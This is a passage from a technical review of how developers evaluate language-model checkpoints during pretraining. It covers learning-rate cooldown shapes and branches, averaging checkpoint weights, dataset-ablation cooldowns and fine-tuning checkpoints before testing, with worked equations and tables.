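| One minus square root | $1-\sqrt{x}$ | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| Lowered linear, 0.7 | $0.7\,(1-x)$ | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| Inverse | $1/(1+9x)$ | 18% | 13% | 26% |

Dremov and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of the cooldown's shape. They trained one model of 210 million weights for 26,400 steps, or 2.7 billion tokens, and started every cooldown from that checkpoint. Each cooldown lasted 6,600 steps and ended at a learning rate of zero. For each shape, they trained several copies on the same text in different orders. They also trained nine reference models from the same checkpoint with a much longer cooldown, to 59,400 steps in total, and averaged their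 weights.

They then split the shortfall of each shape into two parts. With $m_i$ for the model trained on the $i$-th ordering, $\bar m$ for the average of those models' weights, and $m^*$ for the averaged reference model,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(m^*)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{L(\bar m) - L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

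"Variance" here means the amount of loss removed by averaging the copies' weights, and it can be large even if all the copies have the same loss. In the valley picture, copies that stopped at different places on the slopes average to a point near the river. The variance is then roughly the hill part of the loss that the cooldown did not remove, and the bias is the distance the models still had to go downstream.

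Shapes that keep the rate high for longer, such as square and mirror cosine, had low bias and high variance, while shapes that drop the rate early had high bias and low variance. The lowest totals of bias and variance came from one minus square root and from lowered linear at 0.7, which starts the cooldown by immediately cutting the rate to 70% of its peak. Lowered linear did slightly better, and Dremov and colleagues conclude that the square root has no special merit. The two shapes have nearly the same average rate, which may be why they perform alike. The pattern also held for a model of 60 million weights and for a different body of text.

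They plot these differences without giving perplexity figures in the text, but they also compare them with the effect of the optimizer's settings. When AdamW's averages had a longer memory during the cooldown, the worst shape did nearly as well as the best shape did with the usual settings. A team that wants comparable branches should therefore use the same optimizer settings, as well as the same cooldown shape, for all of them.

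The shape of the cooldown seems to make very little difference to benchmark scores. Hägele and colleagues found that a one-minus-square-root cooldown consistently gave a lower loss than a linear one, by a margin that grew with the length of the run. But after 100 billion tokens, their 1-billion-weight model averaged 46.23 on benchmarks with the one-minus-square-root cooldown and 46.20 with the linear one.

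The final rate is also a minor choice. In the tests for LLM-jp-4, the length of the decay mattered much more than whether it ended at zero or at the usual minimum of a cosine schedule. In theory, the hill part is proportional to the learning rate, so stopping at a tenth of the peak rate leaves about a tenth of the hill part. For the gap of 0.07 that Yano and colleagues measured in their smaller model, that would be 0.007. Hägele and colleagues found that cosine runs that ended at zero had a lower loss than runs that ended at a tenth of the peak, but also a slightly lower benchmark average, 45.88 against 46.26. They suspect that the runs that ended at zero stopped improving too early. The difference in the benchmark average is small enough to be noise, and MMLU was higher for the runs that ended at zero.

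### Branching after a loss spike

Training at a high learning rate produces occasional loss spikes, sudden jumps from which the run usually recovers. A cooldown that begins before the run has fully recovered gives a misleading result. Wen and colleagues cooled a model of 100 million weights separately over the last 8% and the last 6% of the same run. The shorter cooldown happened to start right after a spike, and its final validation loss was 0.02 higher than that of the longer one.

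That error is large compared with the cooldown gaps Yano and colleagues measured, which range from about 0.05 to 0.11. A badly timed branch could miss a fifth to two fifths of the gap, and a team might mistake the result for a slowdown in learning. Wen and colleagues recommend either waiting until the loss has settled or branching from a checkpoint saved before the spike. When the loss of their 0.3-billion-weight model spiked at 22.5 billion tokens, they branched from the checkpoint at 22 billion.

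### LLM-jp-4

The LLM-jp-4 run used this method at the scale of a real product. Liu and colleagues chose a WSD schedule because the total amount of training might change and they wanted to compare checkpoints at several stages. They cooled three branches of the 8.6-billion-weight model, each for 100,000 steps, or about 0.21 trillion tokens. The learning rate fell to zero in proportion to one minus the square root of the fraction of the cooldown completed.

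| Branch | Left the trunk at | Ended at | Cooldown as a share of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.89 trillion tokens | 2.10 trillion | 10% |
| Second | 3.98 trillion | 4.19 trillion | 5% |
| Third | 6.08 trillion | 6.29 trillion | 3.3% |

Liu and colleagues evaluated the trunk and the branches on two sets of benchmarks, one of them a broad suite of Japanese tasks. Scores rose steadily on the trunk and faster on each branch. The team plots the faster rise but doesn't quantify it in the discussion, so the size of the gap between branch and trunk for a model of this size remains unclear from their account. The gap was present a third and two thirds of the way through the phase, as well as at the end.

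New data probably doesn't explain these jumps, because the team used one mixture for this whole phase and changed it only afterwards. That leaves the falling learning rate and the 0.21 trillion tokens of further training, but the trunk gained much less from the same number of tokens.

Using the same number of cooldown steps for every branch makes the readings look comparable, but the cooldown takes up a smaller share of each later run. This is the right choice if the number of steps needed is fixed, as the simple valley picture implies. If the number needed grows with the length of the run, the third branch was cooled less thoroughly than the first, and the three readings slightly understate how much the model improved between them. This is a real possibility, because the team found that longer decays kept helping.

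The team also used the third branch as the finished model of the first phase. They began the second phase from the first-phase checkpoint, with more mathematics and code in the data. Near the end of the second phase, after about 10 trillion tokens in total, they lowered the learning rate again over 50,000 larger steps, and scores again rose sharply.

### What branches cost

The team would have needed the third branch anyway to produce a finished model, so only the first two were extra training done for testing. Together they used 0.42 trillion tokens, which adds about 7% to a phase of 6.3 trillion.

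For a general rule, let the branches end at $T_1 < T_2 < \dots < T_K$ tokens, let each cooldown take a share $f$ of the tokens up to its end, and let the last one produce the final model. The extra training is then

$$f\,(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_{K-1})$$

Wen and colleagues give an example with readings at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps and 10% cooldowns. The two early branches take 1,250 and 2,500 steps, so the total is 53,750 steps, 7.5% more than a run with no tests.

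The amount of extra training depends heavily on how the branches are spaced. With $K$ evenly spaced readings, it is $f(K-1)/2$ of the whole run. If each reading comes at twice the tokens of the one before, the earlier branches add up to less than $f$ of the run, however many there are. Cooldowns of a fixed length follow a different rule, since an early branch then takes as much training as a late one. The table applies both rules to a run of 6.3 trillion tokens.

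| Readings, including the final model | Extra cost, each cooldown 10% of the tokens so far | Extra cost, each cooldown 0.21 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3, evenly spaced | 10% | 7% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 45% | 30% |
| 5, at each doubling | 9% | 13% |

Taking a reading each time the number of tokens doubles suits a study of how scores grow with training, because scores often rise by similar amounts with each doubling. It is a poor way to watch a run for trouble, because the later readings are far apart. In this example, the last two come at 3.15 and 6.3 trillion tokens, which leaves a gap of half the run. A team could evaluate raw checkpoints in that gap and start an extra cooldown branch if a score looked odd.

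Even frequent branches may take little compute compared with the older method, in which a team trained a separate cosine run for each length it wanted to measure. Hägele and colleagues estimated the saving for Chinchilla, a set of experiments on how loss depends on model size and data. They assumed four run lengths per model, in the ratio 10 : 15 : 20 : 25. Separate runs would take 70 units of compute, while one trunk with 10% cooldowns would take 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5. Their detailed estimate gives the same ratio, with 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

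But a developer of one large model would not train it four times anyway, so the alternative to a branch is evaluating the raw checkpoint, which requires no further training. Nvidia estimated how much training such branches would have required for its Nemotron 3 Super model, and averaged checkpoints instead.

### Continuing from the cooled checkpoint

A team normally discards a test branch and continues the trunk from the point where the branch split off. Wen and colleagues argue that this wastes training, because the weights also move along the river during a cooldown. Their alternative, WSD-S (the S stands for "simplified"), has only one line of training. The team cools the model, tests it, raises the learning rate straight back to its peak and continues from the cooled weights.

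The tests used models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion weights, measured at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. At each length, a single WSD-S run came within 0.006 of the validation loss of a separate cosine run made for that length. With total training held equal, counting the discarded cooldowns, WSD-S ended with a lower loss than ordinary branches at every model size. It did worse in only one early comparison, on the smallest model.

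The advantage was slight, which the valley theory may explain. In the example above, the ordinary method discards 3,750 steps of cooldown. Their learning rate averages 26% of the peak, so they are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 steps on the trunk, or about 2% of the run.

Hägele and colleagues cite earlier reports that raising the learning rate again does lasting harm, and they recommend going back to the checkpoint from before the cooldown. Wen and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the long period at a low rate, not from the restart. They trained models of 0.6 billion weights for 50 billion tokens on either a WSD-S or a cosine schedule, then for another 50 billion on either schedule. Models that had spent the first half on WSD-S did better in the second half than those that had spent it on cosine, whichever schedule came next. A run of two complete cosine cycles ended with a loss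 0.04 higher than the WSD-S run.

With WSD-S, each test changes the model that the next test measures, a drawback that doesn't appear in its loss figures. Adding a test halfway through changes the final model, and raw scores from just after a restart come from weights that are still close to their cooled-down state. An ordinary branch leaves the trunk untouched, so a team can add one, repeat it with other settings or drop it without affecting anything else. That independence seems worth a few per cent of extra training when the purpose is measurement. WSD-S makes more sense when a developer wants to release models at several stages of one run.

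### Cooldowns that compare datasets

Developers also use short cooldowns to test whether a new dataset is worth using. They run several cooldowns from the same checkpoint, each on a different data mixture, and compare the results. This works well because a model learns a lot from new text during a cooldown, so scores change even on difficult benchmarks after a modest amount of training.

*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, tested new data. They took a model with 8 billion weights that was halfway through training and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens that included the new data. The developers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 based their decisions about datasets on a single test of each one, and the paper shows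 how this can lead to wrong decisions.

They worked with a model of 7 billion weights and started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had already fallen to half. From there they ran cooldowns of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens. One tenth of the text came from the source under test and the rest from the ordinary mixture. For each length they also ran a control, which they call full replay, on the ordinary mixture alone. The value of a dataset $D$ is then

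$$U(D) = S_{\text{control}} - S_D$$

where $S$ is an error score, so a positive value means that the new data helped. The subtraction removes the effect of the falling learning rate and of the extra training, since both branches had the same amount of each.

Ostapenko and colleagues found that the ranking of data sources changed with the length of the cooldown. For medical questions, they compared web pages that a classifier had selected as relevant with pages that a language model had rewritten in other styles. The rewritten pages were better in short runs and the selected pages in long ones. They think the rewritten text was too repetitive to keep helping. Two sources of synthetic mathematics also changed places, though less clearly. They ran most branches only once, so the exact crossing points are uncertain, but a developer who relied on the shortest medical test would have spent money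 on the wrong source.

The score of such a branch no longer measures the trunk, because part of it comes from the new text. It may not even reflect knowledge of the subject. Ostapenko and colleagues added exam-style questions and answers to Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with medicine. Cooling on that text greatly improved the model's medical scores when it had to pick a lettered option or write out an answer. The gain disappeared when they instead compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer's wording, because the model had learned the test format rather than medicine. A team that cooled the trunk on such text would credit the earlier training with a skill the model picked up in the last few billion tokens.

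These comparisons can use more training than the tests of the run itself. Before the second phase of LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues tried eight combinations of five changes to the data, training each for 100,000 steps from the checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens. This took about 1.7 trillion tokens, four times as many as their two extra test branches. Only one change, adding a large mathematics corpus, passed the threshold they had set in advance, and it did so on only one of the two benchmark suites. They don't mention lowering the learning rate in these runs. If the rate stayed constant, every version had a cooldown gap, which cancels out of the comparison unless some of the data would have helped more during a decay.

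Each of the eight could be used to evaluate the trunk only if it kept the old mixture and had a full cooldown. The control branches of Ostapenko and colleagues met both conditions, so a team that includes such a control can evaluate the trunk without extra training.

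## Averaging checkpoints instead of training a cooldown

A team can also approximate a cooled checkpoint without further training by averaging the weights of several raw ones. Each weight in the new model is the mean of that weight's values in the chosen checkpoints, and the team then tests the new model as usual. Recent papers often call this model merging. The idea is older than large language models. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) relates it to stochastic weight averaging, from 2018, and to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990 on minimizing bowl-shaped functions.

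### Why the average lands nearer the valley floor

Suppose two checkpoints lie in the two-weight valley from the background section, with steepness $\gamma = 1$. The older one is at $x = 1$ on one slope and $y = 3.0$ along the river. The newer one is at $x = -0.6$ on the other slope and $y = 3.1$. Their hill parts, $\tfrac12x^2$, are 0.5 and 0.18. Their average is at $x = 0.2$, where the hill part is 0.02, and $y = 3.05$, slightly upstream of the newer checkpoint. Compared with the newer checkpoint, the average has a hill part 0.16 lower and a river part 0.05 higher, so its loss is 0.11 lower.

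If the positions of $k$ checkpoints across the valley are independent and have the same spread, the expected hill part of their average is $1/k$ that of a single checkpoint. But checkpoints a few steps apart aren't independent. In the bouncing equation from the section on cooldown branches, the correlation between two positions $m$ steps apart is about $e^{-\eta\gamma m}$. This correlation decays quickly in steep directions and slowly in gentle ones, so averaging over too short a stretch leaves some of the bouncing in place, just as too short a cooldown does.

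*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a study by ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, gives a version of this argument for any number of weights. It approximates the loss near a low point by a bowl whose curvature is a matrix $H$. A little algebra turns its result into

$$\frac1k\sum_i L(\theta_i) - L(\bar\theta) = \frac{1}{4k^2}\sum_{i,j}(\theta_i-\theta_j)^{\top}H\,(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

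where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of checkpoint $i$ and $\bar\theta$ for their average. The right-hand side can't be negative if the surface curves upward in every direction, and it grows as the checkpoints spread out. The study stresses checkpoints that deviate in opposing directions, but in a bowl any spread helps. The comparison is with the typical checkpoint in the group, however. A team cares more about the newest one, which is further along the river, and the average can lose to that.

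### Choosing the weights

An average can treat all checkpoints alike or favour the recent ones. ByteDance Seed compared three rules, numbering the checkpoints from 1 (the oldest) to $N$:

| Rule | Share of checkpoint $i$ | Shares of four checkpoints, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | $1/N$ | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Linear | $i/(1+2+\dots+N)$ | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| Exponential, with $\alpha = 0.2$ | proportional to $(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$ | 17%, 22%, 27%, 34% |

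A program can also keep a running exponential average, replacing the old average with $\alpha$ times the new checkpoint plus $1-\alpha$ times the old average. If the average starts from the oldest checkpoint and the series is short, that checkpoint ends up with far too much weight, 51% in this example.

Tian and colleagues derive the shares from a cooldown schedule instead, in the method they call WSM, for "warmup-stable and merge". Let $\theta_0$ be the oldest checkpoint and $d_i$ the total change in the weights between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. Every later checkpoint is then $\theta_0$ plus the changes up to that point, and an average with shares $c_0,\dots,c_k$ is

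$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i\,d_i, \qquad W_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k$$

The first change is part of every checkpoint but $\theta_0$, so most of it survives in the average. The last change is part of only one checkpoint, so little of it survives. The average thus replays the trunk's own updates with each one scaled down more than the one before, much as a falling learning rate would scale them. To imitate a given schedule, the team sets the $W_i$ to the learning rates it wants, as fractions of the peak, and works backwards:

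$$c_k = W_k, \qquad c_j = W_j - W_{j+1}, \qquad c_0 = 1 - W_1$$

Here is the calculation for five checkpoints and two of the cooldown shapes in the last section:

| Checkpoint | Linear: rate to imitate | Linear: share | One minus square root: rate to imitate | One minus square root: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ (oldest) | – | 20% | – | 44.7% |
| $\theta_1$ | 80% | 20% | 55.3% | 18.5% |
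| $\theta_2$ | 60% | 20% | 36.8% | 14.2% |
| $\theta_3$ | 40% | 20% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| $\theta_4$ (newest) | 20% | 20% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

A plain mean therefore imitates a linear cooldown. Imitating a one-minus-square-root cooldown means putting nearly half the weight on the oldest checkpoint, because that cooldown drops the learning rate early and makes little progress afterwards. Averaging rules that favour recent checkpoints imitate a rate that stays high and falls late.

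On their Ling-mini model, Tian and colleagues scored 64.1 with one-minus-square-root shares, 64.0 with a plain mean and 63.0 with an exponential average. The first two scores are too close to separate. The exponential average's lower score fits what Dremov and colleagues found for real cooldowns, where shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer removed less of the hill part. ByteDance Seed found that the differences between its three averaging rules shrank as training went on, and chose the plain mean because it was simple and stable.

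### Why the imitation is inexact

The trunk computed each update from its own weights at that step. In a real cooldown, the weights would have been different after the first step at a reduced learning rate, and so would the gradients.

A small case shows the size of the error. Suppose the weights start at distance $x_0$ from the river and each interval between checkpoints at the full rate shrinks the distance to a fraction $t$ of what it was. Three checkpoints are then at $x_0$, $tx_0$ and $t^2x_0$. A linear schedule keeps two thirds of the first change and one third of the second, which corresponds to a plain mean:

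$$\bar x = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 + t + t^2)\,x_0$$

A real cooldown applies the second reduction at the place where the first one left it, and arrives at

$$x_{\text{cooled}} = \left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23t\right)\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac13t\right)x_0 = \tfrac19\,(2 + 5t + 2t^2)\,x_0$$

If $t$ is close to zero, the mean keeps a third of the starting distance and the cooldown keeps two ninths. Shares of 22%, 56% and 22% would have matched the cooldown exactly.

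Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, give a rule for finding such shares for any schedule and any number of checkpoints. Their shares reproduce the cooldown exactly when the loss surface is a perfect bowl and training has no noise. They also prove that no rule can do so in general, because saved checkpoints don't contain enough information. They construct two loss surfaces on which ordinary training passes through the same checkpoints, with the same gradients and losses at each, but a cooldown ends in different places. For small steps of size $h$, the unavoidable error is of order $h^3$, which is tiny for one smooth step. But teams save checkpoints billions of tokens apart, and the proof doesn't guarantee a small error at that distance.

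### How averages compare with real cooldowns

ByteDance Seed tested checkpoint averaging on a family of models that use only part of their weights for any one token. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, averaging constant-rate checkpoints raised the score of the 1.3B/13B model (1.3 billion weights in use out of 13 billion) from 31.1% to 36.6%, or about 9 more problems solved. The 10B/100B model rose from 54.3% to 61.6%, or about 12 more. These gains are small in number but probably not due to chance, because the study reports improvements on several benchmarks and at every model size, though they were smaller where large models already scored near the top.

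The same study compared averaging with a cooldown by splitting the 1.3B/13B run at 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept the learning rate constant and the other lowered it, each for 250 billion tokens. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both branches. Later they were about level with the cooled branch. The later result is more useful because both methods had taken effect by then, whereas the cooled branch had barely begun its decay during the early comparison and was still close to a raw checkpoint.

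Tian and colleagues made the comparison at more points along one run. They started real cooldowns of 100 billion tokens at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens and compared them with plain means of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The averaged models scored close to the cooled ones at all five points. This is stronger evidence for averaging as a test method than their averaged model's 1.3-point lead after the switch to high-quality data, because a team monitoring a run wants to know how well averages work partway through.

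They also tried combining the two methods. Averaging checkpoints from within a cooldown gave no improvement over the cooldown alone. Starting a cooldown from an averaged model gave higher scores at first but no better result at the end. This suggests that averaging and cooldowns remove much the same shortcoming, since doing both should have helped if they removed different ones.

In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured validation loss on much smaller models, with 150 and 300 million weights, trained on web text. They tuned a separate cosine run for each of many run lengths and called the curve of final losses the cosine envelope. The intermediate checkpoints of a single long run at a constant rate, with averaging, stayed close to this curve over a wide range of lengths. Those of a single cosine run did not, as expected from the background section. The averaged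 run therefore gave about the same losses as a whole series of finished runs.

They recommend choosing training settings that do well at every checkpoint, not only the last. A team that averages checkpoints from a run tuned for another purpose may find a larger shortfall. Their theory covers only linear regression. In it, a constant learning rate is best unless what is left to learn lies mainly in the directions in which the data vary most, in which case the rate should fall slowly even with averaging.

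### How many checkpoints, over how long a stretch

Tian and colleagues averaged between 2 and 16 checkpoints from an 80-billion-token stretch of training and compared the results with the last checkpoint. The table gives the mean of four of their five categories (general knowledge, professional knowledge, mathematics and code). It omits the fifth, language modelling, whose score jumped by 15 points from one checkpoint to an average of two and then stayed flat. No other category did this, so the jump probably has a separate cause. The last column gives the prediction from the $1/k$ rule, assuming that removing all the bouncing adds 2.6 points.

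| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing | Mean score | Gain | Gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 59.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 40 billion tokens | 60.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 20 billion | 61.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 61.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 5 billion | 61.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The fit is surprisingly good, given that scores need not change linearly with loss. Averaging four to eight checkpoints gives most of the benefit, and saving them more often mainly uses more disk space.

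Averaging checkpoints' weights also makes a run's scores less erratic. *MaP* (2025) reports that averaging 4 to 8 checkpoints saved 12.5 billion tokens apart made scores steadier on most benchmarks. Unlike averaging the scores, averaging the weights also reduces the cooldown gap.

According to Tian and colleagues, the length of the stretch of training that the checkpoints span, usually called the window, matters more than the number of checkpoints in it. Longer windows gave better scores in their tests, with diminishing returns. ByteDance Seed found that averages of 3 checkpoints scored nearly a point lower at the end of training than averages of 15. Its checkpoints were 8 billion tokens apart, so 15 checkpoints spanned 112 billion tokens while 3 spanned 16 billion, and the longer window may account for much of the difference. ByteDance Seed recommends a spacing of about 4 billion tokens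 for its 0.7B/7B model, 8 billion for 1.3B/13B and 80 billion for 10B/100B, and links the increase to the larger batches that larger models use.

A window can also be too long. In the valley picture, the average lags the newest checkpoint by half the window with a plain mean, and by two thirds of it with one-minus-square-root shares. Late in a run, this lag has little effect. If scores rise by 1 point per trillion tokens, it lowers the score of a plain mean over 0.5 trillion tokens by about a quarter of a point. During a sudden rise like the one in the Index run, at about 35 points per trillion, even a window of 0.1 trillion would lower the score by nearly 2 points.

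A second cost appears where the river bends. Points along a curve average to a place inside the curve, which is up on the bank. If the river has curvature $\kappa$ over a window of length $\ell$, the average misses it by about $\kappa\ell^2/24$, and the extra loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\gamma\left(\frac{\kappa\,\ell^2}{24}\right)^2$$

Doubling the window multiplies this by 16. An average can therefore improve steadily as the window grows and then get worse very quickly.

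ByteDance Seed had this problem early in training, when the weights were still changing fast. At 204 billion tokens, averages of ten checkpoints 16 billion tokens apart scored lower than the raw checkpoint, as did averages of six checkpoints 32 billion apart. These averages included checkpoints from as early as 60 billion and 44 billion tokens respectively, when the model was much worse. Shorter windows still helped at that point, and linear shares worked best because they favour recent checkpoints.

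Averaging over very long windows can also fail late in training. Wang and colleagues averaged constant-rate checkpoints of two public models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and OpenEuroLLM Prelude (9 billion), using WSM shares and their own. Over windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, the two sets of shares gave similar scores. Over about 1.5 trillion, the WSM averages scored lower on GSM8K than the other averages, by 9 to 11 points for SmolLM3 and 33 to 36 points for Prelude. Prelude's gap was partly due to the WSM average failing to generate proper answers at all. Both averages used the same 40 checkpoints, so the low WSM scores can't be explained by the run failing to learn the mathematics, but a team that saw only those scores couldn't have known this.

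More elaborate ways of combining checkpoints do not reliably help. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) tested TIES, a method designed to resolve conflicts between the models it combines, on checkpoints from training on long passages at a constant learning rate. Even the best setting of TIES scored below the last raw checkpoint. The paper's main method is a plain average of the last four checkpoints, chosen partly to exclude stale weights from much earlier in training.

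### Tracking a large run: Nemotron 3 Super

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia used checkpoint averages to monitor a training run of 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. The learning rate was constant for the first 20 trillion tokens and fell over the last 5 trillion. The team saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged them with one-minus-square-root weighting over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. At each point, it tested all three averages on 12 benchmarks and reported the best. Throughout the constant-rate phase, the best average scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint.

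Reporting the best of three biases the reading upward. Suppose the three windows were equally good and each average score carried independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest of the three would then exceed the true value by about $0.85\,\sigma$ on average. The windows share checkpoints and the tests share questions, so their noise is correlated, and a correlation of $\rho$ reduces the bias to

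$$0.85\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\sigma$ at half a point and $\rho$ at 0.75, the bias is about 0.2 points, which is small compared with a gain of 2 to 4 points. It would matter more on a single benchmark, where the noise is larger, or for a team that tried dozens of windows. A team can avoid the bias by fixing the window in advance, or by choosing the window on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

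Nvidia estimates that averaging could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the run, compared with training four cooldown branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion. Those cooldowns are long. Four of the 100-billion-token length that Tian and colleagues used would take 0.4 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the run. The more important advantage may be that a team can test an average at every checkpoint, while training a cooldown branch from each one would take too much compute.

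In experiments at a smaller scale of 30 billion weights, Nvidia found that averaged checkpoints could beat cooldowns of about 0.5 trillion tokens, as Tian and colleagues had reported, but not cooldowns of 1 or 1.5 trillion. In the main run, the averages' lead over the trained checkpoints shrank as the learning rate fell and had nearly disappeared by the end. Even so, Nvidia chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as its final base model. *MergeMix* (2026) likewise uses averages both to imitate a cooldown during training and to produce the final model.

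### When the checkpoints are already cool

The valley picture predicts that averaging has very little effect once the learning rate is low, because little bouncing remains. ByteDance Seed says the same, and a German-English model released in July 2026 provides a detailed example.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 over 5 trillion tokens and kept it there for another 1.6 trillion. They then tried 22 averages of late checkpoints, including some from a further short decay to zero. The best-ranked average raised the German score from 80.10 to 80.34 but lowered the English score from 77.39 to 77.28, and they kept the single checkpoint instead of an average.

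At one hundredth of the peak learning rate, averaging had almost nothing left to remove. The small German gain is also less convincing because it came from choosing the best of 22. The result gives developers a reason to doubt that averaging will improve a finished model with little compute. It has little bearing on raw checkpoints, which a team would average to test a run.

### What averaging reveals about earlier learning

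Averaging takes no gradient steps and uses no new text. If the average of checkpoints up to a given token count scores higher than the raw checkpoint there, the extra ability must come from updates the run had already made. This is the most direct evidence that raw checkpoint scores understate what a run has learned. In the Nemotron run, the data mixture changed only when the decay began, so new data can't explain a gain measured in the constant-rate phase. The main result of Tian and colleagues doesn't rule out that explanation, because their averaged checkpoints had all trained on the new data.

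A run's recent checkpoints together contain enough information to build a better model than a typical one of them. This doesn't show that the raw model already had the ability, because it fails questions that the averaged model gets right, and the run never reached the averaged weights. Single checkpoints also vary a lot, so the size of the gain depends on which one is used for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' task-by-task comparisons, the averages beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 cases but the best checkpoint in only 147. Picking the best of up to 40 scores after the fact favors the single checkpoints, but a large gain on one task may still reflect a poor final checkpoint more than a cooldown gap.

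It is even less safe to conclude that a model learned something during a real cooldown because the cooldown beat an average. The extra gain may come from learning during the cooldown, either from new text or from more of the old. But it may also be earlier learning that the average failed to recover, because the window was badly chosen or because the checkpoints don't determine where a cooldown would have ended. Wang and colleagues proved that no formula can always separate the two. An average with a window fixed in advance gives a rough minimum for how much of the gain at cooldown came from earlier training.

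## Fine-tuning a checkpoint before testing it

Cooldowns and averages correct for the learning rate, but even a fully cooled model can score below its ability. A base model, fresh from pretraining, has learned to continue text. It may not have learned to answer a question, stop after the answer, or put the answer where the scoring program looks for it. A correct solution without a clearly marked answer then counts as a failure.

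In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026), a small mathematical base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rarely solved 395 of the competition problems in the test. On 146 of those, more than a quarter of its attempts ended without a final answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, corrected this, and gains tended to be larger on problems with more unfinished attempts. But the rank correlation was only 0.26, so format explains a small part of the gain.

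A checkpoint's score also depends on how the test is worded. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the training of 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that uses 3 billion for any one token. They ran the same benchmarks with and without worked examples and with different answer formats. On HumanEval, a programming test, the ranking of these methods changed between checkpoints, so a score can change because the model has become better or worse at one format.

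Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses the format problem by training a copy of the checkpoint on requests paired with good answers. The team then tests the copy. The scores are comparable if every checkpoint gets the same fine-tuning.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this idea earlier for forecasting in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They studied tasks on which weaker models score no better than chance and stronger ones suddenly succeed. Models fine-tuned on the task began to succeed at a lower level of capability. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated to predict how capable a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted the results of models trained with up to four times as much compute.

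A checkpoint's score after fine-tuning reflects both what it learned before fine-tuning and what it learned during it, and you can't separate the two from a single score. The same problem arises when a learning-rate cooldown introduces new data. A rise in score from one checkpoint to the next is more informative, because both were trained on the same extra text.

### The 801 run

Cai and colleagues used this method to monitor a training run of 11.8 trillion tokens. Their fine-tuning set has 6.33 billion tokens: about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction following. As a check, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an existing model of the same size, for one pass through the set. The fine-tuned model beat the developer's own finished version on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

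They fine-tuned 23 checkpoints of their own run separately. The 13 earliest got two epochs, because they were worse at following instructions, and the other 10 got one. All of this took about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the run. In two long stretches, the base scores stayed almost flat while the fine-tuned scores rose:

| Stretch of training | Base score, average of 22 benchmarks | Fine-tuned score, average of 13 benchmarks |
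|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 60.96 → 60.76 | 65.34 → 66.83 (two epochs) |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 64.59 → 65.21 | 70.54 → 72.93 (one epoch) |

Cai and colleagues call this false stagnation. A team that saw only the base scores might have stopped training or changed a recipe that was still working.

The checkpoints also ranked differently on base and fine-tuned scores. A Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. The checkpoint at about 5.3 trillion tokens had the best base score of the earlier group but came third after fine-tuning. The one at 7 trillion rose from sixth to first.

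The figure of 0.796 makes base scores look more useful than they were, since much of the agreement comes from very early checkpoints that did badly on both measures. The published scores allow the same calculation for the flat stretches alone:

| Rank correlation | First flat stretch, 6 checkpoints | Second flat stretch, 8 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Base score with fine-tuned score | −0.55 | 0.40 |
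| Base score with amount of training | −0.54 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned score with amount of training | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Within these stretches, ranking the checkpoints by fine-tuned score nearly matched their order in training, but ranking them by base score did not.

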